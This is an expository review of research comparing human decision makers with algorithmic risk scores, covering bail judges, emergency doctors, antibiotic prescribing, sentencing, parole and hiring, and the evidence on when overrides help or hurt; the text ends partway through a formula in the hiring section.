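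Judges may have reasons for decisions that look random in the data, but those reasons can be poor guides to risk. Most cases contain some unusual detail that a judge could mention, and the Harris County results don't show whether these details predicted anything. If such details had generally helped, the real judges in the New York test should have beaten the predicted judge, which never saw them, but they did not. Errors in the data make the New York result more striking, if anything, because a judge who sees the correct record should have an advantage over a model that sees the wrong one.

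*Man and machine* (2026), a review of the field, says a judge can predict badly by responding to irrelevant signals or by combining relevant ones wrongly. The predicted judge mostly tests for the first error, and Rambachan's method tests for the second.

### Mistakes at both ends of the risk scale

Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York judges made systematic prediction mistakes is based on the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, so 20% is five judges. Together they had heard about 243,000 cases. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) gives the details. A model trained on other judges' cases sorted each judge's defendants into ten groups by risk, and the researchers applied Rambachan's test to these groups.

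Twelve of the 25 judges failed this test at the usual 5% significance level. Since one or two of 25 perfectly accurate judges might fail by chance, the researchers applied a strict correction for multiple tests. Five to eight judges still failed, depending on whether the researchers let race, age or the seriousness of the charge affect how much a judge minded each kind of error.

The 20% is a minimum because the test uses the assumptions most favorable to judges about their private information and about everyone they detained. It also can't detect some errors. For example, a judge who thinks all defendants are twice as risky as they really are will look the same as an accurate judge with a stricter cutoff.

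The minimum depends on an assumption about goals. Rambachan and Ludwig point out that this assumption could fail if family circumstances affect both a defendant's risk and the harm of detention. For example, a single mother with nobody to look after her children may be more likely to miss court, and jailing her may also do more harm. A judge who releases many such mothers could fail the test while predicting accurately.

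When the researchers counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges failed the test. When they let judges care to different degrees about missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime, the figure was at least 20% again. Different goals may therefore account for much of the 64%, but the original result still holds.

The judges who failed the test all reacted too little to differences in risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants too much alike. For each of them, the clearest mistakes involved defendants in the lowest two or highest two of the ten risk groups. For at least three-quarters of the judges who failed, those defendants were Black, although Black defendants made up only about half of the cases. No judge failed in the middle six groups, but this is only limited evidence of skill, because defendants in those groups have similar risks and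 a test based on wide bounds can't easily catch a judge who puts them in the wrong order.

Rambachan examined what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who made mistakes, scoring each arrangement on a weighted combination of missed court dates and detentions and assuming the worst about missing outcomes. Replacing these judges only in cases at the two ends of the risk scale did at least as well as leaving them alone, and up to 20% better. Replacing them in every case lowered the worst-case score by up to 25% for some weights.

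This seems to conflict with the large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues reported from ranking everybody by risk. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies scored the decisions. Their main simulation assumed that jailed defendants resembled released ones with similar records, while Rambachan assumed the worst about jailed defendants, which lowers the score of any rule that would release them. But judges may also know something useful about defendants of middling risk, whose records are a weak guide to what they will do. In both studies, the clearest room to improve on judges' decisions is at the extremes of risk.

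All these cases date from 2013 or earlier. In 2019 New York changed the rules on when judges can set bail, and Rambachan and Ludwig warn that their results may not apply under the new rules. The city's judges now see a newer assessment, which recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies in 2021–2023, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025).

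### Testing for heart attacks

An emergency doctor who sends a patient home without a test leaves a smaller gap in the data than a judge who jails a defendant. If the untested patient later has a heart attack, medical and death records will usually show it, but no record can show whether the jailed defendant would have missed court if released.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used this fact in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), a study of emergency patients at a large American hospital. A doctor who suspects a blocked artery in the heart can order a stress test or thread a thin tube into the artery to look for the blockage directly. Both tests are expensive, and the second carries some risk. They are worthwhile mainly if they find a blockage that doctors can treat with a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers trained an algorithm on tested patients to predict whether a test would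 lead to such treatment.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors often tested for blocked coronary arteries in patients whom the algorithm rated as low risk, and these tests rarely led to treatment. Information that the doctors had and the algorithm lacked is a poor explanation for this testing. If the doctors had noticed something worrying about these patients, the tests should have found more blockages than the algorithm predicted.

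Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. They might have seen something reassuring in these patients, so the researchers looked at what happened to the patients over the following weeks. Many had heart attacks or other serious heart problems, or died, and the rates were high enough to justify testing under ordinary clinical standards.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that a test would have helped. The patient might have been too frail for surgery, for example, and the doctor might have known it. The researchers therefore excluded patients whose age or other illnesses made treatment unlikely to help. They also used a natural experiment, since doctors test more patients on some emergency shifts than on others and patients don't choose their shift. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during a shift with more testing did better afterwards. If doctors had been leaving only the patients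 who couldn't benefit untested, the additional testing should have made no difference to these patients' outcomes.

Financial incentives can't easily explain the pattern either. Hospitals that earn money from tests have a reason to test too much, and doctors under pressure to save money have a reason to test too little, but neither incentive explains why doctors would do both at once. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and pay too much attention to obvious symptoms, especially chest pain.

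Fear of lawsuits could have a similar effect. A missed heart attack is presumably harder to defend in court if the patient arrived complaining of chest pain, so a doctor might test such patients even when she knows their risk is low. Some of the unnecessary tests would then reflect different goals rather than bad prediction. Fear of lawsuits would explain less well why some high-risk patients went untested. Rambachan groups this study with the New York bail study as work that addresses hidden goals and information but relies on stronger assumptions than his own test does.

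### Antibiotics in Denmark

When a family doctor suspects a urinary tract infection, she can send a sample to a laboratory, but the result takes days. Waiting leaves a patient who has an infection ill for longer, but an antibiotic prescribed immediately may be unnecessary, and unnecessary use helps bacteria become resistant.

Michael Ribers and Hannes Ullrich studied this choice using Danish health records. Unlike the bail and heart attack data, their data have no selective labels among patients who gave a sample, because the laboratory result arrives whether or not the doctor has already prescribed. Their findings don't cover patients whom doctors treated without sending a sample.

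*Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019) simulated a policy in Denmark that used an algorithm's predictions to delay antibiotics for some patients and prescribe them immediately to others. In the simulation, the policy reduced antibiotic use by 7.4% while treating just as many bacterial infections. The paper predicts larger reductions in other countries because Denmark already uses antibiotics sparingly.

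Their later paper, *Complementarities between Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2024), found that letting the algorithm make every prescribing decision did not improve on the doctors. The algorithm could draw on years of prescriptions and laboratory results, more than a doctor can weigh in a short appointment. But the doctor could ask about symptoms and examine the patient, and so learn things the records contained little about. The best policy left doctors the cases where this private information was most useful and let the algorithm decide the rest, reducing unnecessary prescribing by 20.3%.

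A made-up example shows why dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm can work better than giving them all to one or the other. Suppose the algorithm gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of infection. Their doctors prescribe for 50, of whom 28 turn out to be infected, compared with 12 of the other 50. The doctors can tell these patients apart better than the algorithm can, so they should decide. Suppose the algorithm gives each of another 100 patients a 5% chance. The doctors prescribe for 20, of whom 2 are infected, compared with 3 of the other 80. The patients they chose were still more than twice as likely to be infected as the rest, but 18 of the 20 prescriptions were unnecessary, and it would probably have been better to wait for the laboratory results.

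Whether it would have been better depends on how much a few days of untreated infection would harm the patient, and doctors disagree about this. In another paper on the same problem, Ribers and Ullrich estimated that Danish doctors differ widely both in how well they recognise bacterial infections and in how much weight they give to resistance. A doctor who prescribes at a 5% risk may be bad at diagnosis, or may be treating a patient with weak kidneys for whom even a small chance of infection is too much. A laboratory result that finds no infection doesn't show whether the doctor was wrong to be cautious.

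## Judges who saw a risk score and overrode it

Angelova and colleagues studied a mid-Atlantic city where bail judges have received risk scores since the mid-2000s. They found that most judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. A judge who overrides a score only when she has good reason to should do better than the algorithm.

Before each hearing, the city's pretrial agency gives the judge a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also includes the recommendation and the facts behind the scores, such as the defendant's age at first arrest and number of pending charges. It lists some details the algorithm doesn't use, namely the defendant's race, gender, address, and phone number, if they have one, and a description of the charge. A pretrial officer can add warnings and, with a supervisor's approval,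 recommend an override. Officers recommend overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention.

In one report that the researchers reproduce, the algorithm recommends release with regular in-person check-ins. The report also describes the defendant as homeless and charged with endangering children. The officer recommends detention, adding that the defendant may threaten a victim or witness, shows signs of mental illness, and is already on release for similar charges.

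Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video from the jail and generally lasts less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attends, and the public defender says little. Researchers can therefore read most of the information that a judge has and the algorithm lacks, whereas in most other studies of overrides they can only guess at it.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, judges still overrode more release recommendations (3,784) than detention recommendations (3,142). The judges did pay attention to the recommendations, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to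 detention.

These override rates partly reflect how much money defendants had. The researchers counted defendants as released if they got out at any time before the case ended, including by paying bail. Among defendants released against a recommendation to detain, 82% got out on money bail, compared with 32% of those released in line with a recommendation. So in most of the lenient overrides, the judge set bail and the defendant paid it. Some of the harsh overrides may likewise be cases where the defendant couldn't pay an amount the judge thought they could.

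### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They used the variation in judges' decisions to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher among defendants the judges released than among those the algorithm would have released. Out of 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, and about 132 of those missed court or had a new arrest. If the algorithm had chosen which 830 to release, about 112 would have done so.

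Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. These figures appear in both their 2023 working paper and the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. In the raw data, only 76% of judges did worse. The share rises to 90% after an adjustment for chance, because a judge with few cases can easily look better than the algorithm through luck.

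The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is stronger than the evidence that any did better. The estimate that 90% did worse has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so the share who did better could be anywhere from close to zero to about a fifth. When judges were compared with a machine-learning model that used the same facts as the city's points system, the share who did better fell to 5%.

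Some judges do seem consistently better than others, though. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If the earlier half suggested that one judge was 1 percentage point worse than another relative to the algorithm, she was on average about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

According to the working paper, 69% of the judges did worse than random. If a court chose whom to release by lottery, its misconduct rate would be about the same whatever share it released. The researchers estimate that rate at 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the defendants the judges actually released. In the example of 1,000 defendants, releasing everyone would lead to 147 failures instead of 132. The 170 people the judges detained would thus account for only 15 more failures, a rate of about 9%, which is lower than the rate among those released.

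This estimate is fragile. The margin of error on the 14.7% is about 2 points either way, or 20 failures per 1,000 defendants. The 170 detained people might therefore have added no failures at all, or about 35, and 35 would make them riskier than the people released. The share of judges who did worse than random also changes a great deal with the method and the kind of case, while the share who did worse than the algorithm is much steadier:

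| Comparison by Angelova and colleagues | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curved instead of straight extrapolation | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for the time and shift of the hearing | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Felony cases only | 78% | 14% |
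| Other cases only | 81% | 80% |

The judges did no better when only violent arrests counted, so they don't seem to have been accepting missed court dates to prevent violence. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society also made almost no difference, with 91% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Since the law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, most of the shortfall looks like bad prediction rather than pursuit of another goal. A judge might still pursue a goal that the law forbids, such as sparing parents from jail. To look for signs of this, the researchers repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

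### What the better judges did differently

To find out what distinguishes good overrides, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges. They classed a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. This loose standard makes the high-skill group larger than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. Some of that gap is probably luck, since the researchers used the same cases to form the groups and to compare them.

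The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the recorded facts similarly. Both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone with the same risk score who was not. The researchers also trained one model per group to imitate its decisions from the recorded facts. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm.

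The difference came from how the judges departed from these models. High-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.7 points lower than the model of their own habits, while low-skill judges had a rate 2.8 points higher than theirs. Influences outside the recorded facts therefore improved the high-skill judges' results and worsened those of the low-skill judges.

High-skill and low-skill judges responded differently to some of the information in the pretrial report. Low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges, although an address barely predicts risk. High-skill judges reacted more strongly to a violent charge involving an adult victim, which does predict misconduct. Low-skill judges were slightly more likely to release defendants about whom the pretrial officer had written a warning, after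 accounting for the officer's recommendation and the rest of the report.

But these details explain little of the gap. When the researchers added them to the models that imitate the judges, the high-skill judges still did 1.7 points better than their model and the low-skill judges did 2.5 points worse than theirs. This is puzzling because judges in this court mostly decide from the report. The better judges may notice something in the wording of a charge that the researchers didn't code, or combine the details in ways that the models don't capture.

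Some of the high-skill judges' advantage may also have come from preventing misconduct rather than predicting it. At the same risk score, they were 13 points more likely to order supervision before trial, 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, and 7 points more likely to forbid contact with a victim. Any misconduct those conditions prevented would count as better prediction in this comparison.

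Low-skill judges were 10 percentage points more likely than high-skill judges to set money bail. The report contains nothing about a defendant's finances, so a judge who sets an amount has to guess who can pay it. If she guesses wrong, she may jail a poor defendant she meant to release or free a risky one she meant to hold. Among defendants with the same risk score who were released on money bail, the misconduct rate was 4.6 points lower when a high-skill judge had set the bail. However, high-skill judges also had a 2.9-point lower misconduct rate among defendants released without money bail, and the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

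The clearest example of a bad reason for an override is a judge's reaction to a shocking case. Judges occasionally hear the case of someone arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendant. Yet the judge's release rate fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts before returning to normal. Most of the additional detentions were harsh overrides of low-risk defendants. Release rates fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and hardly changed among high-skill judges, although the difference between the groups falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

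Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. It could also be self-protection, since a judge who has just seen a colleague's decision go wrong may be more afraid of making a similar mistake. Both explanations fit the quick return to normal. The researchers found no sign that the additional detentions lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall.

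Experience, gender, race, party and a law degree did not predict which judges did well. But judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the high-skill group, and their misconduct rates relative to the algorithm were about 2.5 percentage points higher. The researchers tested several characteristics, so one could stand out by chance, but the misconduct result is strong enough to make that unlikely. They suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives.

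In a survey, 28 of the judges rated how much each of 19 factors mattered when they decided whether to set money bail. High-skill judges gave more weight than low-skill judges to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race. These answers agree with the court data, but with so few judges the differences are only just distinguishable from chance.

The researchers warn that their estimates for individual judges are too noisy to use for ranking. A court could still use the findings to decide what to teach its judges, for example to ignore an out-of-state address.

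### Overrides and racial disparities

For most judges, overrides made decisions less equal as well as less accurate. Angelova and colleagues estimated how much more often each judge released white defendants than non-white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again. About two-thirds of the judges had a larger gap than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate, and about a third had a smaller one.

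The researchers also report that judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to have smaller racial gaps, but the evidence is mixed. Judges with smaller gaps were more likely to be in the high-skill group, but the relationship disappeared when the researchers used each judge's exact performance instead of the two groups. If the relationship is real, a court need not choose between accuracy and smaller racial gaps.

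After a shocking case, judges' release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Harsh overrides of low-risk defendants rose by about 11 points for non-white defendants and did not rise for white defendants. A general fear of blame would not by itself explain why judges became so much stricter with non-white defendants than with white ones. The researchers suggest that a stereotype linking violent crime to race would explain the difference.

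### Mercy at sentencing

Judges may properly pursue goals other than preventing crime when they sentence, so an override that raises the risk of another crime isn't necessarily a mistake. Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. In a 2024 study, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined how judges there departed from it. *Man and machine* reports that they found departures towards leniency were associated with a defendant's age, marriage and employment, while departures for Black defendants tended towards longer sentences.

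Leniency based on age may be deliberate. Young people are on average more likely to reoffend, so youth raises their risk scores, while a judge may think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. Data on reoffending can't settle this disagreement. The reason for leniency based on marriage or employment is harder to identify. Being married or employed may signal a lower risk that the tool misses, or a judge may want to avoid breaking up a family or causing someone to lose a job.

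The longer sentences for Black defendants have no comparable justification. Unrecorded differences between cases could explain some of the gap, but we would expect bias to produce this pattern. Judges' discretion to override the score may therefore have allowed both mercy and discrimination, and removing that discretion would remove both.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If it is about right, Virginia's judges weren't clearly worse than the tool, because overall their overrides gave up some of the reduction in imprisonment that the legislature wanted but also prevented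 a little crime.

### Overrides and blame

A judge who releases a dangerous defendant may end up in the news, but nobody learns when a defendant she detained would have been harmless. Self-protection should therefore lead judges to detain too many people. An algorithm's recommendation to release might reduce that pressure, because the judge can share the blame with the algorithm's designers.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a policy change in Kentucky to test whether judges use an algorithm only to improve their predictions. Judges there already received an algorithm's estimate of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, without changing how risk was calculated. If judges used the algorithm only for prediction, the recommendation should have made no difference,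 because it was based on a score they already had.

The recommendation had a large effect. Decisions not to set money bail became about 50% more common in low- and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk cases, where the recommendation didn't change. But the new policy also required judges to consider the scores, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, the recommendation itself still increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk.

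In another check, the share of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people charged with misdemeanours who had no previous convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so learning their scores should have changed little.

Albright concludes that the results are consistent with judges worrying less about blame. They are also consistent with judges simply deferring to the recommendation, treating it as the state's view of how much risk was acceptable and moving their own cutoffs towards it. Under both explanations, the recommendation changed judges' willingness to release people without changing their predictions. Because a recommendation that contained no new facts was enough to reverse many of the earlier decisions to demand money from low-risk people, those decisions can't have reflected private information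 that judges felt strongly about.

Overrides are harder to interpret because judges who follow a recommendation may agree with it, or may privately disagree and prefer to be safe. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models decision makers whose preferences shift in response to a recommendation, and shows that an algorithm that strategically withholds some of its recommendations can lead to better final decisions. Judges also sometimes follow recommendations they should have overridden. Albright cites earlier research on sentencing guidelines by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, in which clerical errors in the recommended sentence changed the actual sentence.

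The influence of a recommendation may not last. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that Kentucky judges gradually returned to their old habits, and *Man and machine* reports that the effect of Virginia's sentencing tool also weakened over time. In both states, the tools' influence shrank, contrary to the common fear that judges will rely on algorithms more and more until they stop thinking for themselves. But a return to old habits isn't evidence of good judgment, because judges who were learning which recommendations to distrust should have become more selective instead.

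Elections provide a more direct test of whether judges act to protect themselves. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Shortly before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote.

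Differences among the defendants don't explain such a brief change. A lenient override is the decision most likely to embarrass a judge, because if someone she released against the algorithm's recommendation commits a crime, an opponent can use that against her. It makes sense that judges avoided these overrides when voters were paying attention. The change also suggests that at other times judges release some high-risk defendants because they think it is right, or at least because they expect no one to notice.

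If lenient overrides were mostly bad predictions, cutting back on them should have reduced misconduct. The researchers found little change, and concluded that public scrutiny of this kind doesn't lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively. The test is not strong, though, because a modest fall in misconduct would have been hard to detect in so few cases. According to the appendix by Angelova and colleagues, only 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election, and they heard 9,513 cases over almost three years. The algorithm recommended detention in about a fifth of those, or fewer than 200 per quarter.

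### Parole officers who changed the level of supervision

Parole officers in Georgia also receive a risk score, but they use it to decide how closely to supervise people who have left prison. The algorithm recommends standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 or 10. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cutoff. Officers gave 1,254 of them stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended and 941 looser supervision.

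Everyone in the study was free, so the researchers could observe whether each person was arrested again within three years, and 61% were. The rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower for people with a harsh override than for similar people whose officers followed the recommendation. Lenient overrides made no clear difference. Assamidanov and Powell take this as evidence that officers' discretion works, because officers add supervision where it helps and remove it where it isn't needed, which frees staff for other cases.

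The results fit that account, but they don't show that the officers predicted risk better than the algorithm. A good harsh override in bail detains someone who would have failed, whereas stricter supervision in parole may itself prevent the failure. The lower arrest rate could therefore mean that officers chose the right people, or that closer supervision helps almost anyone, in which case officers could have achieved the same reduction by picking people at random.

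The people whom officers chose for stricter supervision were also different from the start. They were older and had spent longer in prison, with more convictions for violence but fewer arrests for drug and property offences. Officers may have been worried about how serious a new crime would be, which is sensible, but a count of all arrests doesn't measure seriousness. People with such records may also be less likely to be arrested again for anything, whoever supervises them. When the researchers accounted for criminal history, the estimated benefit fell from 8 points to 6. According to the study, officers in Georgia are assigned to parolees at random, but its main analysis compares parolees who received an override with those who didn't, and officers chose who received one.

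Stricter supervision can also lower arrest figures because an officer who checks on someone more often will probably catch more broken parole rules, and a person sent back to prison for breaking them has less time in which to be arrested. A better test would compare people whose officers override often with similar people whose officers rarely do, and count returns to prison as well as arrests. It would also need to consider race, since white people made up 43% of those whose officers followed the algorithm but 35% of those with harsh overrides. The extra supervision may have helped the Black parolees who received it if it prevents arrests, but it may have sent more of them back to prison if it mainly catches broken rules.

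## Managers and recruiters who overrode hiring scores

Hiring managers also seem to get worse results when they often override a test, though the evidence is less direct than for the mid-Atlantic judges. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that gradually introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The exact job is confidential but resembles data entry, call-centre work or marking standardised exams. Managers saw each applicant's result and could still hire whomever they preferred. The more often managers went against the test, the sooner their hires tended to leave.

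Firms in this industry care a great deal about how long workers stay. Half of the workers whose jobs ended during the study left within 99 days, and the firms had paid to train them for the first few weeks.

The test is an online questionnaire about computer skills, personality, reasoning and how the applicant would handle situations at work. An algorithm compares the answers with those of earlier workers and rates each applicant green (the best score), yellow or red. In the study, 48% of applicants were green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Among hired workers who later left, greens had stayed for 122 days on average, yellows for 110 and reds for 92.

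The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could separate its effect from general changes in the job market. In the first draft, Hoffman and colleagues estimated that testing lengthened job tenure by about 15%, counting only jobs that had ended. A 2017 revision also accounted for the fifth of workers who had not yet left, and the estimate rose to just over 25%. The test could not have had this effect unless managers were paying some attention to the scores.

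### Counting exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues call it an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one does. They count every such pair and divide by the largest number of pairs the manager could have produced with the same applicants and the same number of jobs:

$$\text{exception rate} = \frac{Y_h G_u + R_h (G_u + Y_u)}{\text{largest possible number}}$$

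Here $G$, $Y$ and $R$ are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants, and the subscripts $h$ and $u$ mean hired and unhired.

Suppose ten people apply for two jobs, and five are rated green, three yellow and two red. The manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow hire creates four exceptions, one for each green applicant passed over. The most exceptions she could have made is 16, by hiring both reds over the other eight applicants. Her exception rate is therefore 4 out of 16, or 25%. If she had chosen the two hires by lottery, the rate would have averaged about 34%.

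The actual exception rate averaged 22% across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants and 445 managers. Some managers consistently made more exceptions than others at the same location. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate, or roughly 10 percentage points, was associated with about 6% shorter tenure among the people hired. Testing lengthened tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

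To interpret this, the researchers use a model in which a manager values each applicant at

$$(1-k)\,a + k\,b$$

where $a$ is the applicant's worth to the firm and $b$ is anything else that appeals to the manager, such as a shared hobby or a misleadingly good interview. The weight $k$ is zero for an unbiased manager. Each manager also has some private information about $a$. Managers make more exceptions if they have a higher $k$ and also if they have better information, but only better information improves their hires. If information were the whole story, the managers with the most exceptions should have hired the people who stayed longest. They didn't, so $k$ must matter.

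The managers may still have known something useful, since a manager can be both well informed and biased. Hoffman and colleagues changed their wording to allow for this. In the 2015 draft, they wrote that managers made exceptions because of bias or poor judgement, "not because they are better informed". In the version published in 2018, they wrote that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, "not only because they have superior private information". The model supports only the later wording.

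### Other explanations for the exceptions

If a manager made many exceptions because her green applicants were unusually weak, the people she hired as exceptions should have done better than those she passed over. Hoffman and colleagues could compare the two groups because managers sometimes hired a passed-over applicant a month or more later. Greens passed over for a red stayed in the job about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, which could be chance. The comparison leaves out applicants the manager never hired, who may have been the ones she had the best reasons to avoid.

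Managers might also have accepted shorter tenure to get faster workers. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, such as calls handled or exams marked, for about 62,000 workers. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who did about 1% less work per hour, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate rules out a gain of more than about 1%, which would be small compared with the 6% loss of tenure. But output per hour doesn't measure accuracy or callers' satisfaction.

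Recruiters may also be trying to fill jobs quickly. Someone at the testing company told the researchers that recruiters always have hiring targets, such as 20 people ready to start on 1 March. A recruiter who is two people short in late February may sensibly choose a yellow applicant who can start on Monday over a green one who needs to give a month's notice. That choice would count as an exception, though the firm might approve of it.

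The data record who was hired but not who received an offer, and this is their most awkward gap. If every green applicant turned a manager down, she would appear to have overridden the test despite following it. This would happen most at unattractive workplaces, where people also leave sooner, so it could produce the same pattern without any bad judgement. The researchers compared managers at the same location to reduce this problem. They also repeated the analysis for groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where a manager is less likely to run out of greens, and the result held.

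Managers' discretion wasn't assigned at random, so the study can't show what would have happened if the firms had removed it. Suppose each manager's first few exceptions are good ones, based on something striking in the interview, and the later ones are mostly bad. Managers who made many exceptions would then do worse than those who made few, as they did in the data, but a firm that banned exceptions would lose the good ones too. In that case, a cap on exceptions might work better than a ban. The researchers also warn that managers may have more useful knowledge when the work is skilled or done in teams.

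### Why hiring is harder to grade than bail

New York's judges released about three-quarters of defendants, but managers in the 15 firms hired only 19% of the applicants in an average group. Conclusions about hiring therefore depend far more on the method used to fill in missing outcomes than conclusions about bail do.

Outcomes also go missing at several stages, and not always because someone judged the applicant unsuitable. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, multiplies the chances of passing each stage to get the chance of a recorded success. Suppose a recruiter has a 50% chance of opening a candidate's profile, a 20% chance of interviewing someone whose profile she opens, and a 30% chance of hiring someone she interviews. Only 3% of such candidates are recorded as successes. An algorithm trained to treat the other 97% as failures would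 learn that they were poor candidates, although the recruiter never opened about half of their profiles.

An employer may want someone who stays, works quickly, gets on with colleagues and could be promoted, whereas the bail laws in New York and the mid-Atlantic city name only one or two outcomes for judges to consider. Recruiters also have to consider whether a candidate will accept an offer, as Cowgill and Perkowski point out in *Delegation in Hiring* (2024). A recruiter who passes over a brilliant applicant because he will obviously go elsewhere is considering something that a score for ability omits.

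Some managers also influence whether their hires succeed. If a manager hires someone against the test's recommendation and then trains that person with special care, the hire may succeed because of the training. The recruiters in the 15 firms generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so their exceptions are easier to interpret.

Researchers can get round the missing outcomes by following rejected applicants into other jobs. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a 2026 field experiment on recorded video interviews and AI assessment, tracked its applicants in the labour market afterwards and found that the AI assessment predicted who would find work substantially better than human recruiters did. Other employers may share the recruiters' prejudices, so their decisions are an imperfect standard, but those decisions provide outcomes for people the original recruiter would have rejected.

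### Algorithms that screen résumés

Firms can also fill the gap by interviewing some applicants they would normally reject. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built an algorithm that deliberately selects some of these applicants for interviews, using applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Few applicants there got past the résumé screen, and only 10% of those interviewed received an offer, according to MIT Sloan.

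An ordinary algorithm recommends the applicants most like past successes. If the firm has rarely interviewed graduates of a certain college, the algorithm has little evidence about them, and not recommending them keeps it from getting more. The researchers' alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a familiar kind of applicant has a 12% predicted chance of an offer and gets a bonus of 1 point, because the firm has seen hundreds of them. An unfamiliar kind has a 10% chance and gets a bonus of 6. The ordinary algorithm picks the first applicant, and the algorithm with the bonus picks the second. If the unfamiliar applicants keep failing their interviews, their predicted chance and bonus both fall, and the algorithm stops choosing them.

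In simulations on past applications, Li and colleagues found that the exploring algorithm selected applicants who were more likely to be hired, and more diverse as a group, than those the firm had chosen to interview. The ordinary algorithm also raised the hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black applicants. Li and colleagues measured quality by whether the firm hired the person, so both results depend on its interviewers' judgement and don't show who did the job well.

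A recruiter who rejects an ordinary algorithm's advice and interviews unusual candidates will fail more often than if she had followed it. Some of those failures are a necessary part of learning about people the algorithm has no data on, so counting every failed override as a bad decision would overstate her mistakes.

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that recruiters explore by accident, because they are inconsistent. In the model, a recruiter earns a reward of $r$ for picking a candidate who passes the interview. The better candidate passes with probability $p_1$ and the other with probability $p_0$, but the recruiter has a bias worth $b$ towards the other one. Random influences such as mood add a shock $\eta$ in favour of the better candidate. The recruiter picks the better candidate only if

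$$r p_1 + \eta > r p_0 + b$$

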